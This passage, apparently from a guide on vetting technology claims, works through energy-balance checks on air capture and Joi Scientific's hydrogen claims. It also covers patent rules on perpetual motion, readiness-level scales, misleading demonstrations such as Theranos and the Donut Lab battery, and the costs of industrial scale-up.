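A proposal to do the job with 0.2 GJ of work per tonne would fail. But passing means little, because real machines use much more than the minimum. Engineering studies of capture plants generally put total energy use at roughly 5 to 10 GJ per tonne, which is 11 to 23 times the limit. These are mostly design and modelling figures, not meter readings from plants running in 2025 or 2026. Meter readings would be a better test, because a plant that captures less than its designers expected still has to run its fans and heaters, so it uses more energy per tonne.

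Part of the gap arises because the limit is expressed as work, such as electricity, while capture plants mostly use heat. Suppose a plant needs 2 GJ of electricity and 6 GJ of heat at 100 °C for each tonne. By the Carnot formula, at most 20% of that heat, or 1.2 GJ, could be converted to work. The plant therefore uses the equivalent of 3.2 GJ of work, about seven times the minimum, rather than the 18 times found by adding the heat and electricity directly.

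Speed accounts for some of the rest, because the minimum applies to a process that runs infinitely slowly, which no real plant can do. *Geodesic bound of the minimum energy expense to achieve membrane separation* (2022) derives the least extra energy needed to separate a mixture with a membrane in a fixed time. This extra energy is inversely proportional to the time allowed, so halving the time doubles it. The result is theoretical and covers membranes, while most air capture plants use chemicals that bind the gas. However, those plants also have to work at a useful speed.

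The formula also leaves out the work of moving the air. About 1.3 million cubic metres of air contain a tonne of carbon dioxide, so a plant that captures half of the gas must move 2.6 million cubic metres for each tonne it captures. If the pressure drop across the equipment is 100 pascals, perfect fans would need another 0.26 GJ per tonne, more than half the theoretical minimum for the separation itself. Exhaust from a coal-fired power station may contain 12% carbon dioxide, nearly 300 times the concentration in air. This reduces the volume to be moved by the same factor, but the minimum work of separation falls only by a factor of about 3.7, because it depends on the logarithm of the concentration.

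In uranium enrichment, too, a thermodynamic estimate can give far less work than a real centrifuge needs. *SWU for You and Me* (2009), an introduction to enrichment theory, explains how to calculate the minimum work of separating isotopes and then warns that "the actual work is quite another story".

Air capture is therefore physically possible, but a funder cannot work out from the 0.44 GJ figure how long the chemicals will last, what capturing a tonne will cost, or even whether a plant removes more carbon dioxide than it causes to be emitted. Coal-fired electricity releases close to a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a plant that ran entirely on it and used 8 GJ (2.2 MWh) per tonne captured would cause about two tonnes of emissions for every tonne it captured.

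### Joi Scientific and the missing energy balance

Joi Scientific, a Florida company, said it had a new way to make hydrogen from seawater. CleanTechnica's *Joi Scientific’s Perpetual Hydrogen Illusion Comes Tumbling Down* (2019) reported that one of the company's patents described producing hydrogen with twice as much energy as the electricity used to make it. Another patent put the energy output at more than 400% of the input. The company also suggested that the hydrogen could power the process indefinitely, with some to spare.

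CleanTechnica's *Joi Scientific's Long Hydrogen Illusion* (2026) sets out the few standard figures needed for the decisive calculation. Burning a kilogram of hydrogen releases about 39.4 kWh and turns it back into water, so splitting water to make that kilogram takes the same amount of energy. Ordinary equipment uses about 50 kWh because of losses.

The device could exceed 100% apparent efficiency by absorbing heat from the seawater, as a heat pump would, but it could not reach Joi's 200%. Splitting water takes at least 1.23 volts, compared with 1.48 volts when electricity supplies all the energy. Electricity must therefore supply at least 1.23/1.48, or 83%, of the total, which is about 33 kWh per kilogram of hydrogen. This limits even a perfect device to an apparent efficiency of 120%. Reaching 200% would mean using less than 20 kWh per kilogram.

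The problem is clear if the device is connected to a fuel cell, which turns hydrogen back into electricity. At 200% efficiency, one unit of electricity would make hydrogen containing two units of energy, and a 60% efficient fuel cell would turn that into 1.2 units of electricity. The machine could then run itself forever and still have electricity left over. Even a perfect splitter and a perfect fuel cell would only break even, because the splitter would produce 1.20 units of hydrogen energy per unit of electricity and the fuel cell would turn 83% of that back into electricity (1.20 × 0.83 ≈ 1).

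NB Power, the electricity utility of New Brunswick, Canada, licensed the technology. It hoped to replace coal with hydrogen at its 467-megawatt Belledune power station, according to Greentech Media's *NB Power Licenses Mystery Tech to Build a Hydrogen-Powered Electricity Grid*. Even with the 60% efficiency of a fuel cell, the plant would need about 780 megawatts of hydrogen at full output. Making that hydrogen with ordinary equipment would take nearly 1,000 megawatts of electricity. Without the impossible efficiency Joi claimed, the project would have used about twice as much electricity as it produced.

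Both companies told Greentech Media that NB Power had carried out exhaustive due diligence, and Joi's chief executive, Traver Kennedy, said two years of scalability testing had preceded the licence. According to CleanTechnica, an outside assessor with a doctorate had also approved the technology. But Joi would not explain how the process worked, and scientists at the University of Moncton looked for papers on it and found none. The reported checks could not replace measuring the electricity used and the hydrogen produced, which an assessor can do without learning any trade secrets.

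In 2019 Kennedy told shareholders the company had made mistakes in its calculations. Trade Only Today, which covers the boating industry, quoted him as saying that measurements taken "all the way back to the wall" revealed "poor system efficiencies". This suggests Joi had drawn the boundary too tightly, measuring power somewhere inside its circuits instead of at the socket. A former employee said the true efficiency was about 20%.

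Accounts differ on how much public money was lost. Barnard's recent articles put it at $23 million, but his 2019 article gave a minimum of $13 million, and news reports from the time support the lower figure. Global News' *NB Power CEO grilled over investment in startup company* (2019) reported that Joi received about C$13 million from NB Power and a provincial development agency. The utility was also paying $20,000 a month for a laboratory in Florida. *Questionable Florida investment by NB Power in spotlight at rate hearing*, a CBC News story reposted on a blog by Amos (2020), put NB Power's own share at C$7.3 million.

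The official record confirms the outline but not the total. *In the Matter of an Application by New Brunswick Power Corporation* (New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board, 2020) records that NB Power signed the licence in autumn 2016 and obtained provincial money, but not the federal money it had hoped for. NB Power also removed C$1.4 million of Joi costs from the amount it wanted to recover from customers that year. The Board noted, when discussing a different project, an iron plant, that the utility followed no particular policy when deciding on such investments.

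According to Global News, the province's energy minister said in December 2019 that there would be no more contributions. The minister had given Joi until the end of the year to prove that its technology worked. That test came three years after the licence, although the energy balance was available from the start.

Barnard is not neutral, since CBC had interviewed him as a critic of the deal and he sells technology assessments himself. His account of the company's motives therefore deserves caution, but anyone can check the energy balance.

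Joi began promoting its technology again in 2026. According to CleanTechnica, Joi no longer emphasises the 200% and 300% figures and now talks about plasma and quantum effects, but has not published how much electricity it uses per kilogram of hydrogen. An assessor cannot check a claim without a number, and should ask for one before going further.

A bounding calculation can also show whether a promised benefit matters. Joi presents its use of seawater as a major advantage because it avoids purified water. But desalinating the water needed for a kilogram of hydrogen, about 20 litres, takes only about 0.07 kWh, or 0.14% of the 50 kWh needed to split the water. Even if the method worked, using seawater would save almost no energy.

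### The patent office's exception

Joi obtained patents despite its impossible figures. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) does not ordinarily require a model to demonstrate that a device works, "with the exception of cases involving perpetual motion", according to its examiners' manual. For other inventions, an applicant whose device seems doubtful may choose how to prove that it works.

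The exception helps only if an examiner recognises perpetual motion. In 1980, Joseph Newman called his invention an "Energy Generation System Having Higher Energy Output Than Input", which made it easy to recognise. The Office rejected the application, and Newman sued. In *Newman v. Quigg*, Judge Jackson (1988) quoted the Office's appeal board as saying that an examiner only has to point out that an invention contradicts known scientific principles, and the applicant must then show either that it doesn't or that the principles are wrong.

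Newman said his machine converted some of its own matter into energy. In 1986 the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement laboratory, tested it at the power levels Newman's batteries could supply. The bureau measured input and output with two sets of instruments and swapped the instruments as a check. Output ranged from 27% to 77% of input.

Newman's side objected that the laboratory had left out brief high-frequency spikes of current. One of his witnesses, a physicist, thought the spikes carried much of the machine's output and might be recharging its batteries. The laboratory attributed them to sparking, filtered them out and did not measure battery life. Jackson found that the laboratory had no reason to do more, because Newman had refused to say where it should measure the output.

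A simpler test would have avoided the argument. As the appeal board pointed out, a machine that produces more energy than it uses could run on part of its own output, without an external source. Newman brought 116 nine-volt batteries to the laboratory. If his claim had been true, he could have disconnected them once the machine was running.

Jackson ruled that the invention did not do what Newman claimed and was therefore not useful in the legal sense. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, affirmed the ruling, according to *Inoperability*, a chapter from a book on patent law. Unlike the Paris Academy's refusal to look at such claims at all, this approach lets an inventor win with evidence. It also spares the examiner from having to find the flaw in every machine.

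### When experts wrongly said "impossible"

The main objection to screening on physics is that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. People usually cite flight and space travel, and it is worth checking why experts thought they were impossible.

At the start of the twentieth century, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could produce a practical flying machine. He reasoned that if a machine doubles in length, its weight grows eightfold but its wing area only fourfold. This is correct, but lift also grows with the square of speed, so a heavier machine can fly by going faster if its engine is powerful and light enough. Birds had already shown that something heavier than air can fly, and Newcomb's verdict depended on the engines and materials of his day, not on a law of physics.

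Verdicts against space travel were worse, because some of them appealed to physical law and got it wrong. In 1920 the New York Times mocked the rocket pioneer Robert Goddard for thinking a rocket could work in a vacuum, arguing that it would have nothing to push against. But a rocket moves forward by throwing its exhaust backward, which doesn't require air. The newspaper published a correction in 1969, when Apollo 11 was on its way to the Moon.

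The chemist Alexander Bickerton made a subtler error in 1926. He calculated that escaping the Earth takes about 15,000 calories per gram, while nitroglycerine releases only about 1,500, and concluded that an explosive could not even lift itself into space. Both figures are roughly correct, but a rocket burns most of its fuel on the way and leaves the exhaust behind, so it does not have to lift all its fuel into space. The rocket equation, Δ*v* = *u* ln(*m*₀/*m*₁), relates the gain in speed to the exhaust speed *u* and to the rocket's mass before (*m*₀) and after (*m*₁) burning its fuel. Escape takes 11.2 km/s, which is difficult but possible with an exhaust speed of 4.4 km/s, about what hydrogen and oxygen provide. The rocket needs to start with roughly 13 times its final mass, before allowing for air resistance and gravity.

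Newcomb underestimated engines and materials, but the other two got the physics wrong. The newspaper misunderstood a law, and Bickerton applied a correct one to the wrong system. None of them had correctly applied a well-tested law to the machine actually proposed. However, people remember these cases because the experts were wrong, so they cannot show how often such verdicts are wrong. The many correct rejections of perpetual motion machines seldom become anecdotes.

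Radium is a harder case to judge by energy conservation. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that it gave off enough heat every hour to melt more than its own weight of ice, with no visible source of energy. The energy came from inside the atom, so energy was still conserved, but a strict assessor might have wrongly dismissed the report as perpetual motion. Radium differed from Newman's machine in that other laboratories could measure the heat for themselves.

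An assessor can reduce the risk of repeating Newcomb's mistake by recording the assumption on which each verdict depends. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine weighed roughly 9 kg per kilowatt. A verdict that powered flight was impossible with engines much heavier than that for their power could have been correct, and readers would have known to watch for lighter ones. Similarly, a better miniature cooler would be a reason to reassess the self-filling bottle, but no better component could make Joi's 200% possible.

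## What does a working prototype prove?

A working prototype shows that one machine did one job under one set of conditions. It is strong evidence for the finished technology only if the machine closely resembles the final product and was tested in conditions close to real use. The technology readiness level (TRL) scale rates both similarities.

### What closes each level

NASA accepts that a technology has reached a given readiness level only when its developers have documented a specific kind of result. *The Habitable Worlds Observatory Technology Development Plan* (Bolcar, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the agency's current criteria. The observatory is a planned space telescope, with a mirror about 6 metres across or larger, that would look for signs of life on about 25 planets.

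In the table below, levels 1 to 5 follow the plan and levels 6 to 9 follow NASA's general definitions. A breadboard is a rough assembly of parts that performs the function but does not have the final size or shape. A brassboard is closer to the finished hardware.

| TRL | What the developers have built | Where they tested it | Evidence that closes the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Nowhere | Peer-reviewed account of the principles |
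| 2 | Nothing | Nowhere | Written description of feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Nothing, or a rough breadboard | Anywhere | Calculations or experiments that confirm the predictions |
| 4 | Rough breadboard of a component | Laboratory | Test results that agree with the analysis, and a definition of the relevant environment |
| 5 | Brassboard of a component, with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment | Test results that agree with the analysis, known failure modes, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
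| 6 | Prototype of the system or a major part of it | Relevant environment | Test results that agree with the predictions |
| 7 | Prototype of the system | Operational environment, such as space | Test results that agree with the predictions |
| 8 | Finished system | Qualification tests | Test results that verify the predictions |
| 9 | Finished system | Real missions | Records of operation |

For example, a pump for sandy wells reaches TRL 3 when calculations show that its seal should keep sand out. At TRL 4, the developers run the seal on a bench in clean water and write down how much sand, pressure and heat it will be exposed to in a well. At TRL 5, they run it in sandy water for long enough to learn how it wears out. The whole pump runs in a tank of sandy water at TRL 6 and in a real well at TRL 7. The production model passes its qualification tests at TRL 8, and by TRL 9 people have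 used it to draw water.

From TRL 3 to TRL 8, the results have to match a prediction as well as show good performance. Developers who cannot explain why a machine works cannot tell whether it will still work when they enlarge it or move it. If a pump appears to deliver twice as much water as they calculated, they should check the flow meter before accepting the result.

A rating also depends on what the technology has to do. To photograph a planet like Earth beside its star, the telescope will probably have to keep the incoming light waves steady to within a few picometres, a small fraction of the width of an atom, for minutes or hours. But Bolcar and colleagues point out that the project's performance requirements are not yet stable. If astronomers later ask for better performance, the same hardware could drop a level.

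### How an assessment team works

A technology readiness assessment is the formal procedure for assigning these ratings. GAO divides it into five steps:

1. Plan the assessment and select the team.
2. Identify the critical technologies.
3. Assess each critical technology against the evidence.
4. Write the report.
5. Use the findings to decide what happens next, including how to develop any immature technology further.

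A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet performance requirements within budget and on schedule. On an electric motorcycle with a new kind of battery, for example, the battery is critical but the standard tyres are not. To find the critical technologies, a team can go through a breakdown of the system's parts or, for a chemical plant, a flow diagram of the process.

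A proven technology can become critical again, and need a fresh assessment, if its form or function has changed, if it will face a different environment, or if its maker has altered the manufacturing process. It is easy to leave such a technology off the list of critical technologies without noticing. It then never gets a rating, and the system looks more mature than it is.

GAO encourages developers to assess their own work often, since this is cheap and reveals problems early, but it expects a formal, independent assessment for major spending decisions. The developers know the technology best, but a low rating could cost them their funding. They may also be too optimistic, which GAO blames for cost growth and delays in many programmes. Outsiders have less to lose, although they still depend on the programme for test data and should ask for the original records. Objectivity is one of four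 qualities GAO looks for in an assessment, along with credibility, reliability and usefulness.

Even careful agencies require different levels of technological maturity. GAO warns that a project below technology readiness level (TRL) 7 at its preliminary design review lacks a solid technical basis for its design. NASA aims for only TRL 6 by that review for its Habitable Worlds Observatory. The agency has an obvious reason to accept less, because TRL 7 would mean flying a prototype of a very large telescope in space.

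### What a demonstration can hide

In a test, someone records everything that bears on the result, whereas the organisers of a demonstration choose what the audience sees and can mislead people without lying.

A prototype demonstration may leave out an input. Joi Scientific's hydrogen process looked efficient until someone measured the electricity at the wall socket. In 2018 the American truck maker Nikola released a video of its electric lorry moving along a road. Gravity was pulling the lorry down a gentle slope, because it could not drive under its own power.

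Developers may show only the runs that worked. A device that succeeds one time in five has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.8¹⁰), so one good video is weak evidence of reliability. A complete record of runs is much better evidence, but it has to be long. After 30 successes in a row, an assessor can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 10%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

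A short demonstration can hide wear, overheating or stored energy. If a supposed generator produces 100 watts and its case has room for a 1 kWh battery, it has to run for more than ten hours to show that the power isn't all coming from a battery.

Human help is harder to detect. Orffyreus's perpetual motion wheel passed its inspections because people were turning it from the next room. Today, the help might come from a remote operator guiding a robot or a technician readjusting a machine between runs. Some help is reasonable at an early stage if the developers log every intervention.

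Most of these problems disappear if an outsider chooses the sample, the conditions and the stopping time, and records the failures too.

### Theranos

Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003, used convincing demonstrations to hide a missing component. It promised to run more than 200 laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip, using a machine small enough for a pharmacy. It raised more than $700 million.

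According to the journalist John Carreyrou, whose reporting exposed Theranos, visitors to the company's early demonstrations saw real blood flowing through a real cartridge. The device did not always produce a result, however, so the staff displayed one they had recorded on an occasion when it worked. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that Theranos took blood from prospective investors by finger-prick but often analysed it on other manufacturers' machines. According to the regulator, the company used its own analyser for only about 12 of the tests it sold to patients.

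Theranos's investors could watch the blood go in and read the result, but they could not see the analysis, which was the entire invention. To test the claim, an outsider would have had to follow each sample from finger prick to printed result and send a second sample from the same person to an ordinary laboratory. Carreyrou reports that a consultant to the pharmacy chain Walgreens asked to see the Theranos laboratory and compare its results with a hospital's. Theranos refused, but Walgreens still opened Theranos centres in its shops.

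In 2015 researchers at Mount Sinai in New York sent 60 healthy volunteers to Theranos and to two conventional laboratory companies for the same common blood tests. Theranos reported results outside the normal range 1.6 times as often as the other companies. That was a reason to distrust the service, but as ordinary customers the researchers could not tell which machine had analysed the blood. In 2016 Theranos voided two years of results from its own device, and in January 2022 a jury convicted its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors.

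### Donut Lab's battery

The case of the Finnish company Donut Lab is still unresolved. In January 2026 it announced a solid-state battery at CES, a technology trade show in Las Vegas. An ordinary lithium-ion cell has a liquid electrolyte, the material through which charged particles move between the two electrodes. A solid-state cell has a solid electrolyte, which could make it safer and lighter.

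Donut Lab's claim about its battery's maturity was even larger than its claims about performance. It said the battery was ready for vehicle manufacturers to use, which corresponds to TRL 8 or 9. Duggan (2026), in *Verge Motorcycles makes history*, reported on 5 January that motorcycles with the battery were already available to customers.

The claims are probably physically possible. In the University of Maryland's *Wachsman comments on solid-state battery readiness* (2026), Eric Wachsman, who researches solid-state batteries and founded a company that makes them, said the cells did not violate any law of thermodynamics but that the data left "a lot to be desired". A working motorcycle would not have proved the claims. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted an expert who thought high-end conventional cells could deliver everything promised for the motorcycle except the cost.

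Donut Lab published the reports of tests it commissioned from VTT, Finland's national research centre, and Intertek, a commercial testing company. VTT tested one type of cell, V1, from February and a variant, V1.5, in September.

| Claim | Outside measurement | Not publicly tested by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges in five minutes | 80% in under five minutes, 100% in seven to eight (V1) | Repeated fast charging of a whole battery pack |
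| Stores 400 Wh/kg | 409 Wh/kg (V1.5) | The cell intended for mass production |
| Lasts up to 100,000 cycles | 50 cycles on a damaged cell (V1) | Nearly all of the claimed life |
| Keeps over 99% of its capacity from −30 °C to 100 °C | Above room-temperature capacity at 80 °C and 100 °C (V1); 97% at −30 °C | How long the cell survives at these extremes |
| Has a solid electrolyte | None | The electrolyte |

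*Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 Charge Performance Test* (Haavisto and Hentunen, 2026) describes a good but limited test of a single cell. The engineers charged it at 286 amps, eleven times the current that would fill it in an hour. The cell reached 63 °C with metal heat sinks on both sides. When they used only one heat sink, it reached the safety limit of 90 °C and they had to interrupt the run. They then strapped the cell more tightly to the metal and tried again, and it reached 89 °C. Because they recorded this change, readers can see how much the result depended on cooling.

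Cooling would matter even more in a vehicle. The cell returned at least 98.4% of the electric charge but only about 82% of the energy, roughly 90 of the 109 watt-hours put in. A pack of 200 such cells would lose nearly 4 kWh per cycle, most of it probably as heat during those few minutes of charging. VTT tested a component in a laboratory, so its result fits TRL 4 better than TRL 8. Even TRL 4 requires agreement with a published or at least documented analysis, and Donut Lab has not disclosed the chemistry needed for such an analysis.

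Haavisto and Hentunen followed the customer's test plan, which did not include weighing the cell. The cell held about 91 watt-hours, so it would have weighed 228 grams at 400 Wh/kg and 303 grams at the 300 Wh/kg of a good lithium-ion cell. That difference is large enough to measure on a kitchen scale. Electrek's *Donut Lab solid-state battery* (2026) complained in March that five VTT reports had still not covered energy density or cycle life. Electrek had earlier observed that the company was proving the easier claims first.

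VTT did weigh a cell in September. Hentunen (2026), in *Donut Battery V1.5 Energy Density Test*, measured 409.3 Wh/kg on a cell the report calls an "energy-optimised variant" of V1. He discharged it over about ten hours, down to 2.3 volts, whereas the standard discharge in February took about an hour and stopped at 2.7 volts. Both changes increase the energy the cell delivers. The figure is real, but conventional technology can reach it too. According to Electrek's *Donut Lab hits 409 Wh/kg in battery lab test, but credibility is gone* (2026), the American company Amprius sells a liquid-electrolyte cell rated at 450 Wh/kg.

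Battery designers can usually gain energy density by giving up charging speed or lifespan, so good results mean much less when they come from different cells. No published test shows one type of Donut Lab cell both charging in minutes and storing 400 Wh/kg. Evertiq's *U-sväng för Donut Battery* (2026) reports that the company plans to mass-produce a later generation instead of the cell that reached 409 Wh/kg, and there were no public test data for that later generation.

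Donut Lab's claim of a 100,000-cycle life is the hardest to check. *Donut Lab Solid-State Battery V1 5C Cycling Test of a Damaged Cell* (Hentunen, 2026) covers 50 cycles. A battery that steadily lost 20% of its capacity, a common definition of the end of its life, over 100,000 cycles would lose 0.01% in 50. Two successive discharges of the V1 cell in February differed by 0.06%, so a loss that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. A 50-cycle test can reveal a very bad battery but cannot confirm a life of 100,000 cycles. Even at five minutes to charge and five to discharge, 100,000 cycles take almost two years, so unless Donut Lab began such a test by early 2024, its figure must be an extrapolation.

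The cell's chemistry is in dispute. In June a battery researcher known as Ziroth, with more than 20 experts, concluded that the V1 cell was an ordinary lithium-ion cell. Electrek's *Donut Lab's 'solid-state' battery exposed as regular li-ion in damning investigation* (2026) summarises their evidence. At half charge the cell sat at 3.7 to 3.8 volts, which is typical of lithium-ion and too high for the sodium-based chemistry they understood Donut Lab to have promised. VTT's measurements of how the cell swelled during charging also showed a kink characteristic of graphite, and sodium ions are too large to fit between graphite's layers. These outsiders got more out of the test data than the customer had asked for, but their evidence is indirect because none of them opened the cell.

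Donut Lab replied in September with a chemical analysis by Intertek. Lambert (2026), in *Donut Lab really wants us to believe its 'miracle solid-state battery' is real*, reports that Intertek found only 3.4 parts per million of lithium and 632 of sodium, while a lithium-ion cell contains lithium in the percent range. But Donut Lab had taken the cell apart itself and had only those two elements measured. Evertiq's *Donut Labs batteri testat av Intertek* (2026) adds that Intertek's report does not identify the type of cell or mention V1.5. Both findings could be correct if they concern different cells. An independent laboratory could resolve the question by choosing a cell at random, measuring its performance and then opening it.

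The temperature results are mixed. At 100 °C the V1 cell's pouch lost its vacuum, which Electrek thought raised questions about durability. In October, *Donut Battery cold-weather test points to resilient performance at -30°C* (Sandle, 2026) reported 97% at −30 °C, which is impressive but slightly below the claim.

Donut Lab's claim that its battery was production-ready could be checked without a laboratory. The company had promised first deliveries by the end of March 2026. According to Electrek, the first motorcycles were for Verge's own fleet, to help refine manufacturing, and its chief executive admitted that the cell VTT had tested was not the one customers would get. In September, the battery was still not in any production vehicle on the road. A former executive of a partner company has filed a criminal complaint, and Donut Lab denies wrongdoing.

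### From prototype to product

Donut Lab could report every measurement honestly and still be years from a product. In the review that Héder cites, most Boeing projects used less than a tenth of their total funds to reach TRL 6, the stage at which a prototype works in a relevant environment. At that rate, a team that has spent $10 million to get there still needs more than $90 million, although people who see the prototype running may reasonably think the work is nearly done.

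This is one company's experience, and the proportion will differ elsewhere, but the reasons for it are more general. According to GAO, after TRL 6 the developers still have to complete detailed drawings, build more realistic prototypes, make the parts work together and show that they can manufacture the product consistently at an acceptable cost. A failure at that stage may force them to change the part that the original prototype seemed to have proved.

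### Software and machine learning

A successful test of software that learns from data may not stay valid. The program can work well on the examples its developers collected and then fail when users, cameras or habits change. Researchers have therefore adapted the scale in several ways. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) review these adaptations and try to combine them.

Alexander Lavin and colleagues proposed ten levels, from 0 to 9, with formal "switchbacks" that send a project back to an earlier level. If a deployed system needs a new learning method, for example, the team rates the reworked part as it stands instead of keeping its old rating. The top level also requires continuing checks for drift in the incoming data and the system's accuracy, while the top level of NASA's scale requires only a record of successful operation.

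Fernando Martínez-Plumed and colleagues plotted readiness against generality, meaning the range of tasks a system can handle. A program that recognises one kind of part on one production line might be at TRL 9, while one that recognises any object anywhere is at a much lower level. They found that only narrow applications reached the highest levels at the time. A rating therefore means little until the developers specify the range of tasks. The same rule would help with hardware, since a battery that works in a laboratory at 25 °C works in a narrower range of conditions than one that works in any vehicle.

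Vasquez and colleagues built an automatic classifier that rates a project from a written description. One language model identifies the most realistic setting in which the developers have shown the system working, and proposes a level from 1 to 9. Six others each check for one kind of weakness, such as poor data or doubtful legal rights to use it, and can cap the rating at 6 or 4. An ordinary program takes the lowest of these numbers, then caps the result at 7 if the field is regulated and the description mentions no certification. A final model reviews the case and can lower the rating but cannot raise it.

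A trial on ten graduate theses compared the panel with a single language model using Martínez-Plumed's version of the scale. The single model's ratings averaged 6.2 and the panel's averaged 4.5. The single model gave technology readiness level (TRL) 7, an operational prototype, to a method that had reconstructed one physical object with a real camera. Its assessment included the caveat that one object was a narrow test, but the rating stayed at 7. The panel gave that thesis a 5. The panel also found a data problem in a thesis on detecting tomatoes that a single model using the new scale had missed. The lower ratings are more plausible for student projects, but no experts had rated the theses, so the trial could not measure accuracy.

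The classifier caps a score only when the description mentions a problem, so an applicant who reports unbalanced data loses points they would have kept by not mentioning the imbalance. This weakness matters more for promoted technology than for theses. Human assessors can ask for a missing measurement, and should treat a refusal to provide it as evidence.

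## Can it be made at industrial scale, and at what cost?

After building a good prototype, developers still have to learn how to make thousands or millions of copies, from materials they can buy and at a price customers will pay. How hard this is depends on the product. *What does it mean for a technology to scale?*, an essay on technology research, compares a cancer drug that sells for about $10,000 per 100-milligram dose with ammonia at less than $1,000 a tonne. The drug costs about 100 million times as much per gram, so its maker can afford a slow, wasteful process that would ruin an ammonia producer.

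How hard a material is to produce can depend on the process. Chemists first made aluminium in small batches with expensive reagents, and it became cheap only when producers switched to electrolysis. An assessor therefore has to judge a specific production process.

### What changes with size

Some reactions that run safely in a flask overheat in a tank. A reaction releases heat throughout the vessel's volume, but the heat escapes only through the walls, whose area grows more slowly than the volume as the vessel gets bigger. Suppose a reaction releases 20 watts per litre in a cube-shaped vessel, and each square metre of wall carries away 300 watts for every 1 °C difference between the contents and the coolant. In a one-litre vessel, the contents settle about 1 °C above the coolant. In a 10,000-litre vessel, they would settle about 24 °C above it, but they may keep getting hotter because most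 reactions speed up and release heat faster as they warm. Engineers can add cooling coils, but the cost estimate for the laboratory version may not include them because that version didn't need them.

Impurities can build up when a factory reuses its solvents or gases, as most have to. If each pass adds one part per million of an impurity, and the plant replaces 5% of the solvent between passes, the level climbs towards 1/0.05, or 20 parts per million. A chemist who starts every experiment with fresh solvent never sees more than one part per million. At the higher level the impurity may corrode pipes or disable a catalyst. The operators can replace more of the solvent each time, but then they have to buy and dispose of more, which may cause pollution that nobody noticed in the laboratory.

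Yield, the share of started units that turn out good, falls quickly as the number of production steps rises. If each of 20 steps spoils 1% of the units, 82% turn out good (0.99²⁰), but if each spoils 5%, only 36% do (0.95²⁰). A maker that spends $60 on every unit and finds the faults only at the end would pay $73 per good unit in the first case and $167 in the second.

Machines in a line also stop one another. Eight machines that each run 95% of the time, with no storage between them, run together only 66% of the time (0.95⁸) if they fail independently. Ogle and Carpenter explain in *Calculating the Capacity of Chemical Plants* that even when all the machines run, the slowest one sets the pace. Speeding up any of the others therefore doesn't increase the line's output.

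Finally, there may not be enough of a material. One type of electrolyser, a machine that splits water to make hydrogen, uses iridium as a catalyst. If each kilowatt of capacity needs 0.4 grams, building 100 gigawatts a year would take 40 tonnes of iridium, while the world produces only about seven or eight tonnes a year. Better manufacturing would not close that gap unless designers used less iridium in each machine.

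### Ullman's questions and manufacturing readiness levels

David Ullman, who writes about engineering design, records six "original technology readiness questions", of which the first is about manufacturing:

1. Can known processes make the technology?
2. Have the developers identified the critical characteristics that control how it works?
3. Do they know how far those characteristics can safely vary, and how sensitive they are?
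4. Have they identified the ways it can fail?
5. Does hardware exist that demonstrates a "yes" to the first four questions?
6. Can people control the technology throughout the product's life?

The third question largely determines the yield. Suppose a coating must be 50 micrometres thick, and the product fails if the thickness is off by more than 2 micrometres. If the factory's coating thickness has a standard deviation of 2 micrometres, about 32% of the units will fail. Halving the standard deviation cuts this to about 5%. A factory needs to know both the tolerance and the variation to plan its costs, even though a laboratory can make a working sample without knowing either.

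A project can continue if the answer to the first question is no, but its developers then have to invent a process as well as a product. None of the six questions covers the product's cost.

Manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) do cover cost. GAO's *Best Practices* (2010) explains that a joint group from the US defence department and industry developed them to help assess manufacturing risks, at a time when weapons programmes often ran into trouble as they moved into production. The scale has ten levels, one more than the TRL scale:

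| MRL | What the maker has done |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Identified what manufacturing would involve, then developed a concept and a proof of concept |
| 4 | Shown that it can produce the technology in a laboratory |
| 5–6 | Made prototype components, then a prototype system, under conditions resembling production |
| 7 | Made systems under conditions representative of production |
| 8 | Proved the process on a pilot line and become ready for low-rate production |
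| 9 | Succeeded at low-rate production and become ready for full-rate production |
| 10 | Met all requirements at full-rate production |

Manufacturing readiness levels (MRLs) are tied to technology readiness levels (TRLs). DoD expects a technology to reach at least TRL 7 before MRL 8, and MITRE's *TMaF MRL with OE I Critical Activities* (2025) calls for TRL 9 at MRL 10, when the remaining design changes should be few and mostly improve quality or cost. By MRL 7, the maker should have started to reduce unit costs, assessed its suppliers and planned any purchases with long delivery times. DoD still maintains the MRL scale, and DSIAC's *Defense Systems Digest* (2025) announced a new edition of the handbook for assessors.

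An MRL records what a maker has already achieved. It is much less useful to an investor who wants to predict what a plant will cost and how well it will run before anyone builds it.

### RAND's study of pioneer plants

In the late 1970s the US Department of Energy had the same problem with synthetic fuels, whose estimated costs kept rising faster than inflation. It commissioned the research organisation RAND to find out why. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, collected confidential data from 34 firms on 44 chemical, oil and minerals plants in the United States and Canada, with more than 400 items of information on each plant. Most used some new technology, and a few standard plants provided a baseline.

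RAND first compared 106 cost estimates for 40 of the plants with what the plants actually cost. It removed the effects of unexpected inflation, new regulations, strikes, bad weather and decisions to build a bigger or smaller plant. Estimators generally expected to be as likely to guess too high as too low, but early estimates averaged less than half the final cost:

| Stage of the estimate | Usual expectation, as a share of actual cost | Average result |
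|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 60–140% | 49% |
| Before the project was fully defined | 70–130% | 62% |
| End of project definition | 80–120% | 78% |
| Engineering at least 30% complete | 90–110% | 83% |
| Engineering nearly complete | 95–105% | 93% |

RAND found that all outside causes together, including the inflation and regulation that companies often blamed, explained only about a quarter of the average underestimate. Most of the rest came from new technology and from estimating a plant's cost before anyone had studied its site or designed it properly. In some cases managers had rejected an estimate as too high and had it reduced, and the reduced figure was usually even further from the actual cost. RAND left those cases out of its analysis, so the averages may understate the problem.

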